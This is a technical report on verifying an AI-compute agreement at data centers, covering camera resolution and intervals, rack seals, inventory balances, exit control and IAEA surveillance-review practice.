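The standard has no level for server trays. Axis also warns that the levels apply to people looking at images, not to software, and that light, lens quality and image compression can change the result. A verifier would therefore have to test its cameras on real racks, with trays installed and removed. It should also specify the edition in any contract that cites the standard. According to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4*, 250 pixels per meter was enough to "identify" a person in the 2014 edition but is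 only enough to "characterize" one in the 2025 edition.

#### Correcting for the angle

The figure of 640 is an average, and a camera in a narrow aisle will not provide it evenly. A lens 1.2 meters from the middle of a 6-meter row has to reach 3 meters to each side. The angle it needs is

2 × arctan(3 / 1.2) ≈ 136°

An ideal lens that kept straight lines straight would still give 640 pixels per meter along the whole row. But lenses this wide are usually fisheyes, which bend straight lines and spread the pixels about evenly across the viewing angle, so the middle of the row, which is closer to the lens, gets far more pixels per meter than the ends.

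To calculate the difference, convert 136 degrees to 2.38 radians. The image has 3,840 / 2.38 ≈ 1,613 pixels per radian. At a distance *x* from the middle of the row, in meters, the number of pixels per meter along the row is about

1,613 × 1.2 / (1.2² + *x*²)

This gives about 1,340 pixels per meter in the middle of the row and 185 at the ends. Heights shrink less than widths because the lens views the distant racks from the side but not from above. For slots level with the camera, a tray front is about 59 pixels high in the middle and 28 at the ends. A missing tray should be visible along the whole row unless a handle, cable or door frame hides the slot from the side. The label character is 4 pixels high at best and about half a pixel wide at the ends.

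The lens also limits how much of the nearest racks fits in the picture. If the image is 2,160 pixels high and the camera is halfway up the racks, the picture covers about 1.9 meters of the 2.3-meter rack directly opposite. The verifier has to make sure the strips cut off at the top and bottom contain no trays.

The same type of calculation can compare the three positions. In the table, the ceiling camera has a 180-degree fisheye lens and is 3 meters above the floor, and the camera at the end of the row has an ordinary 90-degree lens. Both cameras are in the middle of the aisle.

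| Position | Height of a tray front, good case | Height of a tray front, bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite row | 59 pixels (straight ahead) | 28 pixels (end of the row) |
| Ceiling | 24 pixels (2 m above the floor, directly below) | 5 pixels (0.5 m above the floor, directly below) |
| End of the row | 84 pixels (1 m away) | 14 pixels (6 m away) |

The 14 pixels in the last row are less useful than they look, because at that distance an entire rack is only about 21 pixels wide. The opposite row is the best camera position for checking slots, and the other positions are better for following people and equipment through the aisle.

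Each of the two cameras could instead cover only half of the row. Each lens would then need an angle of view of about 103 degrees, and the average density would double to 1,280 pixels per meter. But a technician in front of one camera would no longer appear on the other. Since 28 pixels are probably enough to show a missing tray, the second view seems more useful than the extra detail.

Reading serial numbers would require a different system. Assuming a legible character needs about 15 pixels, the camera has to supply 5,000 pixels per meter, so an image 3,840 pixels wide covers only 0.77 meters. The example site would need roughly one camera per rack, or 1,400 in total. The serial numbers are also on stickers, which a host could move to a dummy, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case shows.

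These figures apply only when the racks are lit. A data center can run with its lights off when nobody is inside, and the IAEA handbook warns that a loss of light eventually makes surveillance inconclusive. The agency developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. A data-center verifier would need either its own lamps or lighting that the host cannot switch off.

### How often the cameras record

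The IAEA sets the image interval so that the camera takes at least two images if someone moves an item, because two images show which way the item was going. A fixed interval has to be "significantly shorter than the fastest removal time". A change in the scene or a signal from another device can trigger the images instead.

If a camera records at a fixed interval, a removal may begin just after an image. To guarantee two images of the removal even then, the interval can be at most half the time the removal takes. If the fastest removal takes two minutes, for example, the camera must record at least once a minute, and more often if the verifier wants a margin.

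The rule leads to different intervals in different places. Fournier reports that IAEA cameras record more often in enrichment plants than in storage areas, where someone may have to install a crane before moving material. Data-center trays are much easier to move than spent fuel.

#### The time needed to remove a tray

No one appears to have published a timing for removing a compute tray, so the time has to be estimated from the steps involved. Lenovo's procedure for the GB300 NVL72 begins with switching off the tray and unplugging its external cables. The technician then opens the handles, slides the tray out until it stops, presses a latch on each side and moves the tray onto a lifting tool. Draining the coolant takes about five minutes at the prescribed pressure, but this happens after the tray has left the rack, so those minutes add no protection against removal.

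Other designs take longer. Lenovo's *Remove the compute tray*, for a different server, calls for two people and a lifting device that can support 181 kilograms. In Nvidia's *Motherboard Tray* instructions for the DGX B300, the technician shuts down the system and labels all the cables before unplugging them and pulling out the tray. But the Vera Rubin demonstration suggests that someone with access to an open tray could take out a board in seconds. The verifier would have to run its own timing tests on each server model, using people who are trying to be fast.

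A violator can also ignore the manual. Two strong people could skip the lifting tool, pull the cables without labeling them and accept the risk of damage from cutting the power. Suppose they need 30 seconds from touching the first cable to carrying the tray away, which is a guess that a verifier should replace with measurements. The longest acceptable interval is then 15 seconds. An interval of 10 seconds guarantees three images of every removal and leaves some margin.

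A five-minute interval between images would fall far short of the rule. A 30-second removal starting at a random moment would have a 10 percent chance of appearing in an image. If the host also needed 30 seconds to insert a dummy, the chance of photographing some part of the swap would rise to 20 percent. At that rate, the cameras would almost certainly record at least one of 98 independent swaps in a large theft, but the chance would be only 67 percent with five swaps.

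These odds assume that the host does not know when the camera records. If the interval is fixed, a host that learns the time of one image can predict every later one. Encrypted traffic on the host's network could reveal that time if the camera sends each image as soon as it takes it. The host could then begin each swap just after an image and have almost five minutes to finish. Irregular intervals would prevent this, but they would not guarantee two images of a removal. A swap also looks much like a repair in an image, so the reviewer needs the repair records to tell them apart.

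#### Recording only when something moves

A motion trigger seems to solve the problem by letting the camera record once a second while someone is at a rack and store nothing while the aisle is empty. Curtis and Myjak explain how this works in the camera module of the IAEA's current system. At high resolution, the camera divides its sensor into 4,800 tiles and compares their brightness in successive scenes. When the change exceeds a threshold, the camera stores up to 8 images from before the event and up to 255 from after it. At one image per second, a single event can yield more than four minutes of images.

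The threshold is difficult to set. If it is low, shadows and reflections trigger recordings, and in a data center blinking status lights might too. Raising it can make the camera miss real movements. Curtis and Myjak report that finding the right balance usually takes several reviews. The camera stores nothing when it misses a movement, so nobody can correct the error later. A host could practice on a similar camera elsewhere, trying slow movements or dim lighting until it found a way to stay below the threshold.

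Ordinary work can trigger too many recordings. In areas of enrichment plants where people are always present, motion-triggered cameras produce thousands of files a month, and reviewing them all can lengthen an inspection by a day or more. A host could deliberately generate as many files by sending staff up and down the aisles.

In busy areas, cameras usually record at fixed intervals, and review software detects movement in the images afterward. The inspector marks the parts of the image that matter, such as the fronts of the racks, and sets the sensitivity for each. If a setting turns out to be wrong, the inspector can change it and search the same images again. However, the camera has to store every image, including those of an empty aisle.

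Curtis and Myjak propose triggering cameras with radiation detectors, which react to a passing uranium cylinder but not to a passing employee. Accelerators emit no such radiation, so the closest substitute may be a sensor that detects when a tray loses power or someone opens a rack door. Any of several triggers can start the camera module recording. A verifier can therefore use door and motion triggers while also taking images at fixed intervals, which will continue if a trigger fails.

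### The number of images

A camera that takes an image every 10 seconds produces 8,640 images a day, and the 280 cameras together produce 2,419,200. At one image every five minutes, each camera produces 288 a day and all 280 produce 80,640.

| Image interval | Images per day at the example site | Images guaranteed during a 30-second removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,419,200 | 3 |
| 15 seconds | 1,612,800 | 2 |
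| 1 minute | 403,200 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 80,640 | 0 |

Storage is manageable. At an assumed one megabyte per image, taking one every 10 seconds would produce about 2.4 terabytes a day for the whole site. Each camera would need about 780 gigabytes to store 90 days of images. Sending everything to the verifier continuously would take a connection of about 224 megabits per second. The older cameras in the IAEA handbook stored up to 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte card, enough for 17 days at one image every 10 seconds.

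Reviewing the images is harder, because inspectors could not examine 2.4 million a day one by one. Nearly all of them would show the same racks with nobody in front of them. The software can skip these only if it can reliably tell an unchanged scene from one with a small but important change. A verifier can collect fewer images in the first place if something other than the camera can show that a rack has stayed closed.

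### Seals on the rack doors

A seal on a closed rack door can provide that evidence. If the seal is intact and the rack has no other opening large enough for a tray, nobody has removed a tray since the inspectors attached the seal. The cameras then only have to show that nobody has bypassed the seal and what people do when they open the door, instead of catching every possible 30-second removal.

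The IAEA's electronic seal consists of a loop of optical fiber and a small electronic unit. The unit sends pulses of light through the loop about eight times a second and records the time and duration of every opening. Inspectors can query the seal remotely, and it can trigger a camera. The example site would need 1,400 seals, with one loop running through the front and back doors of each rack. Fournier reports that the IAEA had more than 23,000 seals of all types installed at nuclear facilities in 2016, so the site would need about 6 percent as many.

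A seal is of little use if someone can get into the container another way. The IAEA handbook requires inspectors to examine the container and the attachment as well as the seal, including the container's whole surface, since someone might have cut through it. Manufacturers design racks to be easy to service, with side panels and hinges that come off. The verifier might therefore have to block the hinges and fasten the panels before relying on a seal on the door.

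The work of sealing racks depends on how often staff open them for maintenance. Suppose staff open each rack once a month, counting all types of work. That makes 16,800 openings a year at the example site, or about 46 a day. The IAEA's traditional metal seals are cheap, but each works only once, and inspectors send it to headquarters to confirm its identity. The site would use almost as many as the 20,000 that the agency was checking each year around 2011. If an inspector needed 15 minutes to remove, check and replace each seal, the work would take more than 11 hours a day. Curtis and Myjak similarly conclude that sealing every cylinder and process station at an enrichment plant would require inspectors to be there continually.

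Electronic seals avoid most of these visits because they are reusable. In 2011 the IAEA allowed a plant's own staff to attach them, provided that an inspector verified the seal before anyone detached it. By 2016, according to Fournier, operators could both attach and detach them, and inspectors would compare the recorded openings with the declared activities. A data-center host could then respond to a coolant leak at night without waiting for an inspector. But the record only shows that the door was open from, say, 2:10 to 2:40, not which of the 18 trays someone touched, so the cameras have to cover that half hour closely.

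The combination greatly reduces the number of images. Suppose all 280 cameras take an image every five minutes, and each opening makes two cameras take one every second for 30 minutes. The 46 daily openings add about 166,000 images to the 81,000 regular ones. The total of about 246,000 is a tenth of what the 10-second interval produces, and the coverage is more detailed when someone is working on a rack.

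The verifier can also save on seals by running one loop through several racks. The IAEA's fiber can be more than 1,000 meters long, so one loop could secure a row of ten racks, and the site would need 140 seals instead of 1,400. But whenever staff opened one rack, all ten would be unsealed. With monthly maintenance on each rack, this would happen about ten times a month in every row. Shared loops make more sense for racks that the agreement requires to stay off, since nobody should need to open them often. Sealing each tray separately would keep 17 trays secure while a technician worked on the eighteenth, but the example site would need 25,200 seals, more than the IAEA had installed worldwide.

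Relying on the seals to decide when the cameras record is risky. If a camera waits for a signal from the seal, a host that learns to open the door without breaking the loop will be photographed only once every five minutes. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely removal route with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. Cankaya considers seals and cameras useful layers of defense but doubts that complete protection against a highly capable adversary will be available soon. A verifier facing a state could therefore keep the 10-second interval even on sealed racks and use the seals to decide which images to review first. This would save no storage, but the cameras would still record a removal if the seal failed.

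## Following removed hardware to the storeroom and the exit

A failed accelerator has to leave its rack, which takes it out of view of the aisle cameras. The verifier then has to follow it until the host reinstalls it, destroys it or sends it away. Repairs would give a host good cover for a diversion, since technicians already have a reason to open trays, remove accelerators and ship them elsewhere.

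### The route of a failed tray

Suppose one of the four accelerators in a tray at the example site fails. A technician takes the tray to a workbench, replaces the failed accelerator and puts the tray back in its slot. The failed accelerator goes to a storeroom and later to the manufacturer or a shredder. The table shows one way to check each handover.

| Handover | What the camera shows | What has to match it | Who compares them |
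|---|---|---|---|
| Rack to cart | The slot, the time and the person | A repair order for that tray | The verifier's reviewer |
| Cart to workbench | A sealed cart leaving the aisle and arriving at the workshop | The seal's record of openings | The verifier's reviewer |
| Workbench to storeroom | One accelerator coming out of the tray and another going in | Both serial numbers, and attestation from the repaired tray | An inspector |
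| Storeroom to manufacturer | A sealed container leaving through the exit | Shipping papers and the manufacturer's receipt | The verifier and the manufacturer |
| Storeroom to shredder | The part going into the machine | The serial number and a certificate of destruction | An inspector who is present |

Cameras at the rack can distinguish a tray that is down from one that has been removed, which attestation cannot do. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, the system at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications that supplied the failure rate used in earlier calculations. Delta's servers were unavailable for an average of nine to ten minutes a day, or 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the time. One was out of service for 19 hours after a memory error, although it only needed a reset. At the same rate of unavailability, about 150 to 175 of the example site's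 trays would be down at any moment. That is more than the 98 trays that hold enough accelerators for a prohibited training run in 30 days, so if the verifier relied on attestation alone, a host could pass off 98 missing trays as ordinary downtime. The recordings can refute this by showing that the trays were taken out of their slots and carried away.

The workbench needs the closest watch. A tray is too big to hide under a coat, but once its lid is off, someone could slip a single accelerator into a bag. If the site has 450 failures a year and each one sends a whole tray to the bench, 1,350 working accelerators will pass through along with the broken ones. A camera directly above the bench can show one part coming out and another going in, as long as the technician's hands do not hide a second exchange, but it cannot show whether the removed part was broken.

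Attestation can help identify which accelerator was removed. After the repair, the tray should return four valid attestation responses, three from original accelerators and one from the replacement. The original accelerator missing from the list should be the one in the container bound for the storeroom. If it is broken, it cannot respond, and someone could have moved its label, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, so an inspector has to examine it physically. If checking a repaired tray takes 20 minutes, as assumed for the first count, 450 repairs a year would take inspectors 150 hours.

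Records the host did not write are the most useful for tracking parts that leave the building. Avellar and Grunewald would check exports against the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the recipient's warehouse reports, and a verifier could check returns to the manufacturer the same way. They also suggest that owners who have to send in a chip use an established shipping company, which makes it harder to send one from another location. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using customs data to track AI hardware across borders, which would provide another outside record when the manufacturer is abroad. If the manufacturer is in the host's country, there is no customs record and the host's government may be able to influence the receipt, so inspectors would have to see the parts arrive.

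### The inventory balance

The verifier can combine these checks into one equation for the whole site:

opening count + arrivals − verified departures = closing count

The counts include everything in the racks, on the workbenches and in the storeroom. Nuclear inspectors use the same equation and call any difference between the records and the count "material unaccounted for". With powders and liquids, a small difference may only reflect imprecise measurement. Accelerators can be counted and identified individually, so the difference should be zero. If it isn't, the register should show which ones are missing.

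Suppose the example site begins the year with 100,800 accelerators in its racks and 600 spares in its storeroom. During the year, 450 accelerators fail, technicians replace them with spares, and the host buys 450 new spares. By year's end, the manufacturer has confirmed receiving 300 of the failed accelerators, and inspectors have watched another 100 being destroyed.

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
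| Opening count | 101,400 |
| Arrivals | + 450 |
| Returns confirmed by the manufacturer | − 300 |
| Destruction witnessed by inspectors | − 100 |
| Expected closing count | 101,450 |

The inspectors should find 100,800 accelerators in the racks, 600 good spares and 50 failed parts awaiting disposal, for a total of 101,450. Suppose the host lists the 300 parts as shipped, but the manufacturer confirms only 280. The verifier subtracts 280, so the expected closing count rises to 101,470. The inspectors still find 101,450, so 20 accelerators are missing, enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit for an undeclared cluster. If the verifier had accepted the host's shipping list, the expected count would have matched the inspectors' count.

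Inspectors also have to attest newly arrived parts before adding them to the count. Otherwise, if 20 of the new spares are dummies, the host can remove 20 genuine accelerators without declaring them, and the year-end count will still be right. Undeclared genuine arrivals are a problem too, because the host can later use the hidden surplus to cover a loss.

### How many accelerators need replacing

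The figure of 450 replacements a year comes from the rate of about 0.45 percent that Avellar and Grunewald give for Delta. Cui and colleagues do not state this rate, but it follows from their data. Staff replaced four of Delta's 448 A100 accelerators in 895 days because they no longer started up. They also replaced two of its 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. To find the rate, divide the replacements by the total time in service:

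- A100: 448 × 895 / 365 ≈ 1,098 accelerator-years
- H100: 608 × 146 / 365 ≈ 243 accelerator-years
- Together: 6 / 1,341 ≈ 0.45 percent a year

The figure is correct, but it is based on only six replacements. If failures are independent, six replacements are consistent with a true rate from about 0.16 to 0.97 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). For the example site, this means between 165 and 980 replacements a year. The H100s alone had a rate of 0.82 percent, but that estimate is even less certain because it is based on only two replacements. Delta's accelerators were also busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time on average, and heavier use might wear them out faster.

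The six replacements do not include hardware that staff replaced during initial testing, when errors were almost ten times as frequent as in regular operation. A preliminary version of the study, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), found serious memory errors in six of 848 accelerators, mostly during testing, and reports that staff probably replaced them. The same share at the example site would be about 710 accelerators. Repair traffic at a new data center may therefore be heaviest when inspectors are least familiar with the site.

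Other published figures are much higher. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that Meta had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If half came from the accelerators and their memory, they failed at a rate of about 8.6 percent a year. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a conference talk by two Nvidia engineers (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), uses a failure rate of 0.01 percent to illustrate why large operators should expect failures every day. If that is a daily rate, it amounts to 3.65 percent a year.

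| Source | What it covers | Rate per year | At the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, all accelerators | Replacements | 0.45% | 450 |
| Cui and colleagues, H100s only | Replacements | 0.82% | 830 |
| Hoffman and Smith | Failures, as an illustration | 3.65% | 3,700 |
| 3DTested | Failures that interrupted training | 8.6% | 8,700 |

The rates for failures and replacements are not directly comparable, because most failures do not require a new part. Delta recorded more than 16,600 critical errors but only six replacements. Meta probably replaced far fewer than 8.6 percent of its accelerators a year, though an operator in a hurry might replace a suspect part rather than investigate it. A verifier should still be able to handle several thousand removals a year. At 8,700 removals a year, checking repaired trays would take 2,900 hours, more than one full-time inspector could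 work in that time.

### How a small loss can hide in repairs

Even at a constant failure rate, the number of failures varies from year to year. If 450 failures are expected in a year, the standard deviation is √450, or about 21. A host that declared 20 working accelerators broken and removed them would raise the total to 470, which is within the normal variation.

Removing 392 accelerators in one year, the number in 98 trays, would raise the total to 842. The verifier couldn't rule out chance, because 842 is within the range of 165 to 980 that the Delta data allow. It could do so only if it knew that the expected number was 450. After several years of records from the same site, the verifier could make a better estimate, but a host that planned ahead could inflate its failures from the start to make a high rate look normal.

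Computer logs would not expose the false failures either. Delta had about 12 critical errors per accelerator per year, and at that rate the example site would have roughly 1.25 million a year. A host could point to a genuine error for almost any accelerator it wanted to remove, so the verifier would need a stricter standard for what counts as broken. Crusoe's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a support page from a cloud company, describes one possible basis. When a row of an accelerator's memory fails, the chip permanently replaces it with a spare. The H100, H200 and B200 allow up to 512 such repairs before they meet the criteria for return to the manufacturer. An inspector could ask to read the repair count, preferably using equipment that the host does not control. The count would not help with an accelerator that no longer starts, which was the case for all four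 A100s that Delta replaced.

The verifier's rules are safer if they don't depend on why a part left its rack. If broken chips stay in the count, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host gains nothing from faking a failure unless it also gets the part past the seals and the exit, or puts a dummy in its container. To catch dummies, the verifier could limit how long failed parts stay in the storeroom, for example to 90 days, and examine a random sample of them in a laboratory.

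Tolerating small differences would also be risky. Suppose the verifier treated a difference of 0.01 percent, or ten accelerators at the example site, as a clerical error. If the host updated its register every 90 days and diverted ten accelerators each time, it would have 20 after 180 days, enough for an undeclared cluster, though collecting 392 would take almost ten years. The verifier should therefore investigate every missing serial number and keep the case open until someone finds the part or proves what happened to it.

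### Controlling the exits

Portal control works best with as few exits as possible. One door could handle all freight and another all staff, while inspectors seal every other opening large enough for a tray. Fire doors are an exception because people must be able to open them from inside. They need an alarm and a camera, and if one opens unexpectedly, inspectors may have to recount the nearest racks.

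The host would declare each freight shipment in advance, listing its contents and serial numbers. If staff return failed accelerators in lots of ten, 450 accelerators a year would make 45 shipments, and inspectors could easily open all of them. Even 8,700 a year would make only two or three shipments a day. Other outgoing freight is harder to control, because someone could hide accelerators among discarded drives, network equipment or packaging. Opening every box would take time, and the host may not want inspectors handling drives that contain secret data. An X-ray scanner could show whether a closed box contains something like an accelerator, though the verifier would need reference images of ordinary server parts.

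Weighing works for large equipment. An NVL72 rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so it needs a loading dock and a truck, and its absence would be obvious on a scale. An H100 plug-in card weighs only about 1.2 kilograms. Accelerators in an NVL72 are built differently, so this figure is a rough guide. If a truck scale measures in steps of 20 kilograms, 16 such cards weigh less than one step, and a change in the fuel level could hide many more. Weighing individual boxes is much more useful, since a scale accurate to 10 grams would reveal one extra card in a box of known contents.

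People can carry parts of this size, so the verifier also has to decide whether to search them. Some operators already do. At Microsoft's Azure data centers, people pass through full-body metal detectors when they enter and leave the server floor, and through another security scan before they leave the building. Google also lists metal detectors among its data center security measures. These checks help protect data as well as equipment. An accelerator contains more than enough metal to set off a detector, but technicians also carry metal tools, so a guard has to look at what caused the alarm.

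### Are existing fences and cameras enough?

Scher and Thiergart think that existing measures such as fences and cameras are probably sufficient for portal control if the host and verifier monitor them jointly. They rate its feasibility as "high", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle, and expect it to take less than two years to set up. The rating does not measure how many thefts the system would catch. They describe their estimates as quick and preliminary, have low confidence in most of them, and assume strong political support.

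Their view is plausible for whole racks, because a fence leaves few routes for a truck and a camera at the gate can record each truck that passes. It is also plausible for theft against the host's wishes, because the host's guards then want to stop the thieves. Scher and Thiergart assume such cooperation when they suggest that current security may be enough to prevent chip theft.

Elsewhere, however, the same work assumes that the host may be trying to cheat. In that case, the guards work for the violator and can wave a technician through the metal detector, while a shared camera at the gate will show a person with a bag, as on any other day. The existing equipment may be sufficient for joint monitoring, but the verifier's own staff would have to run the detector, choose which boxes to open and be able to hold a shipment until they are satisfied. Someone would also have to check the fence,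 which was built to keep intruders out, for openings through which staff could pass parts to the outside.

### The precedent at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union tried portal control on a large scale at missile factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the intercontinental SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. From July 1988, American inspectors lived there and monitored the exits around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah. START, a later treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, continued the monitoring at Votkinsk from 1994 until the treaty expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, dropped the monitoring.

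The inspectors watched the factory's exits but did not have free access to the factory itself. They used scales, sensors and measuring equipment to find vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. Under the INF Treaty, they could have up to eight missile canisters a year opened. They also had an X-ray system, CargoScan, that could show part of a missile inside its closed canister. The Soviet side wanted the images to reveal no more than necessary. In March 1990, during a disagreement over how to operate the system, the plant sent out missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The United States protested, and the two governments had to negotiate before scanning could proceed normally.

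In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports no known major failures of the verification systems under the INF Treaty, START and New START. This is encouraging, but undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Portal monitoring was also only one part of these systems, alongside satellites, declarations and inspections elsewhere. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before extending them to more important long-range ones. An AI agreement could similarly begin with portals at a few sites.

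Votkinsk shows that rival states can accept foreign inspectors at a sensitive factory for more than 20 years. It is weaker evidence on whether portal control would work for accelerators. A missile stage is several meters long, so the inspectors could ignore cars, handbags and small boxes. A data-center verifier looking for single accelerators can't set such a size limit. As the CargoScan dispute showed, both sides also need to agree before any crates are scanned on what the image may show, who keeps it and whether a shipment has to wait during a disagreement.

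### A laser curtain at the door

The Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking, which combines cameras and laser scanners, could guard an exit as well as a row of racks, making it harder to take hardware out undetected. The scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and uses the reflected light to measure distances. Anything that crosses the plane changes the measurements, even in the dark. The camera helps the reviewer see what the object was.

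The scanner could also record the shape of objects passing through a storeroom door. If it makes 25 sweeps a second and a cart passes at one meter per second, it measures a slice every 4 centimeters. A tray 80 centimeters long would produce 20 slices, probably enough to distinguish it from a person or a stack of cables. An accelerator 15 centimeters long would produce about four. If the accelerator were in a bag or box, the scanner would measure only the outside of the container.

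A laser curtain would therefore be most useful at doors that trays should rarely pass through, such as the one between the server hall and the offices. At the freight exit, where large objects pass every day, inspectors would still have to open or X-ray them. The curtain's use at nuclear sites does not prove that it can recognize trays on a crowded cart, so a verifier would have to test it with real hardware, including trays on their side, inside other equipment or under a cover.

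### Watching the racks or watching the doors

Monitoring the exits takes far fewer cameras than monitoring the racks, but more people. The example site needs 280 cameras for its rows and 20 for its exits, with five at each of the four. Keeping two inspectors at one portal around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. Sealing the freight exit outside working hours would reduce this to two inspectors for a 40-hour week. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. That estimate is for checks on mechanisms built into chips, so it doesn't establish what permanent portals would cost.

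| | Cameras at the racks | Control at the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Main expense | 280 cameras and the review of their images | Inspectors and scanning equipment |
| Main intrusion | Images of the hardware and of staff at work | Searches of people and freight |
| Earliest detection | When a tray leaves its slot | When hardware leaves the building |
| Main weakness | Parts already in the workshop or storeroom | Changes inside the building, and small concealed parts |

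Which method is more intrusive depends on what the host wants to protect. Rack cameras may reveal how the host arranges its computers and when it changes them. Inspectors at the door learn little about either, but they search employees and may delay urgent shipments. The operator of a military data center might prefer the searches, while a commercial operator with many visitors might prefer the cameras.

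The methods also give the verifier different amounts of time to react. If reviewers see the images promptly, rack cameras can reveal a suspicious removal while the tray is still in the building. A portal gives the verifier one chance to stop the tray. Once the tray is past the portal, the loss may go unnoticed until the next full count. With a count every 90 days and a theft at a random time, the average delay is 45 days, while a violator with 392 stolen accelerators could finish a prohibited training run in 30 days.

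Door control and rack cameras each miss violations that the other can detect. Door control would not reveal that the host had reconnected hardware inside the building or replaced its declared accelerators with others smuggled in before the portals opened. Rack cameras would not show what happened to a spare that never entered a rack. If the agreement only requires accelerators to stay where they are, door control checks compliance more directly and with less equipment. If it also restricts how the host connects or uses them, the verifier needs to see the racks.

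Neither is good at detecting a single accelerator that someone removes at the workbench and carries out in a bag. A few more cameras in the workshop and storeroom would probably help more with this than another hundred in the aisles, because nearly every loose accelerator has to pass through that small area. A verifier that could not afford the full system could start with the workshop, the storeroom and the freight exit, then add rack cameras where the hardware is newest or the repair records look odd.

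## Reviewing the recordings by eye: the IAEA's experience

Someone must examine the images from an aisle camera to detect anything. IAEA inspectors have searched surveillance recordings for decades, so their routine shows what the work involves and how much of it a small staff can do.

### How an inspector reviews a batch of images

A review begins when the images arrive, over a secure link or on storage media that inspectors collect during a visit. The review software then decrypts the images and checks their signatures, as the IAEA handbook explains. If a signature fails or a stretch of time is missing, the inspector can start investigating before viewing any images.

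*VideoZoom* (Blunsden and Versino, 2011) describes the next steps at a plant that handles spent nuclear fuel in flasks (heavy shielded containers, also called casks). A flask enters the building through a hatch, stops in a decontamination area, goes to a pond, and later leaves by the same route. The inspector marks the hatch and the pond as areas of interest, and the software flags a scene change when the average brightness of an area differs enough between successive images. The inspector looks at the flagged images and skips most of the others.

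The inspector labels each relevant image with an event, such as "pond entry", and the labels, sorted by time, become the review report. A complete visit by one flask should produce four labels: hatch entry, pond entry, pond exit and hatch exit. If a pond entry has no later exit, either the inspector has overlooked an event or the flask is still in the pond.

The inspector then compares the report with the operator's declaration. The footage may show an undeclared movement or lack a declared one. Either can have an innocent cause, such as a wrong date or a blocked view. According to an IAEA brochure (2020), the agency raises anomalies and inconsistencies with the state and can add follow-up checks to its plan for that country.

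A data-center verifier could use the same routine, with the rack fronts as areas of interest and the host's repair orders as the declaration. Suppose the footage shows a technician pulling out a tray at 2:15 a.m. The reviewer looks for a repair order for that tray, then for images of the tray or its replacement going back in. If either is missing, the verifier asks the host about it. Even if both are there, the reviewer still needs the attestation results from after the repair to rule out a dummy tray.

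### The size of the IAEA's task

The IAEA had 1,359 cameras in 752 surveillance systems at 231 facilities in 33 states and Taiwan at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It shared the use of another 411 cameras that belonged to national or regional authorities. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, gives a figure of over 1,300 for 2021. The table adds the earlier figures from the handbook, Fournier's article and the brochure.

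| Year | Cameras | Facilities sending data remotely |
|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | about 1,000 | not given |
| 2016 | over 1,400 | not given |
| 2018 | 1,563 | 137 |
| 2021 | over 1,300 | not given |
| 2024 | 1,359 | 167 |

The drop after 2018 does not necessarily mean the agency watches fewer places. The 2024 figure leaves out the shared cameras, and the brochure does not say whether the 2018 figure includes them. The agency also planned to replace its older cameras with NGSS models by about 2020, and one NGSS camera can record four views at once.

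The IAEA does not appear to publish how many hours its inspectors spend reviewing images. It reports 14,777 days of field verification in 2024, but these cover every kind of inspection work. The brochure puts the number of inspectors at around 275, or about one for every six cameras in 2018. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, a 2021 paper from the IAEA and two American laboratories, describes the reviews as taking significant time and intense focus. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, warned that the growing volume of surveillance data would continue to strain the agency's resources.

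The test material in the VideoZoom work gives a rough estimate of how many images the IAEA's cameras take. It came from nuclear plants in sets of about 16,000 images, each covering several months. If each set covered three months, a camera took about one image every eight minutes, or 180 a day. At that rate, the IAEA's 1,359 cameras would together take about 245,000 images a day. The true number could be much higher, since some of the cameras record far more often.

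With an image every ten seconds, the example site would produce ten times as many images as that estimate. Even the arrangement that records less, in which seals on the rack doors trigger extra recording, would produce about 246,000 images a day. A verifier would then get as many images a day from one data center as the IAEA, on this estimate, gets worldwide.

### From GARS to Next Generation Surveillance Review

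For more than two decades, inspectors have used the General Advanced Review Station software (GARS). It can check signatures, enhance images, and display footage from several cameras together. Its scene-change filter saves the most work but would need careful setup in a data center.

The filter averages the brightness of each area, so it can miss a small change in a large one. Suppose an inspector marks a row of ten racks with 180 slots as one area, and a missing tray makes its slot 50 steps darker on a scale of 256 shades of gray. The average changes by only about 0.3 steps, which a slight flicker of the lights could also cause. The inspector could mark every slot separately, but the 280 cameras would then need 50,400 areas.

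The filter also ignores everything outside the marked areas. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, notes that this can work well for regular processes but not for irregular ones, which may happen in unexpected places. In a data center, someone could take a panel off the end of a row without changing anything in the marked areas around the slots.

The centre developed VideoZoom to remove this limitation. The program compares whole images point by point and registers any change of more than 20 gray steps. It joins neighboring changed points into a region and follows the region from image to image, so a moving object leaves a continuous trace. If something changes later in the same place, the program starts a new summary picture so that the later event doesn't cover the earlier one. In a demonstration with a mock uranium cylinder, it condensed 6,945 images into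 465 summaries.

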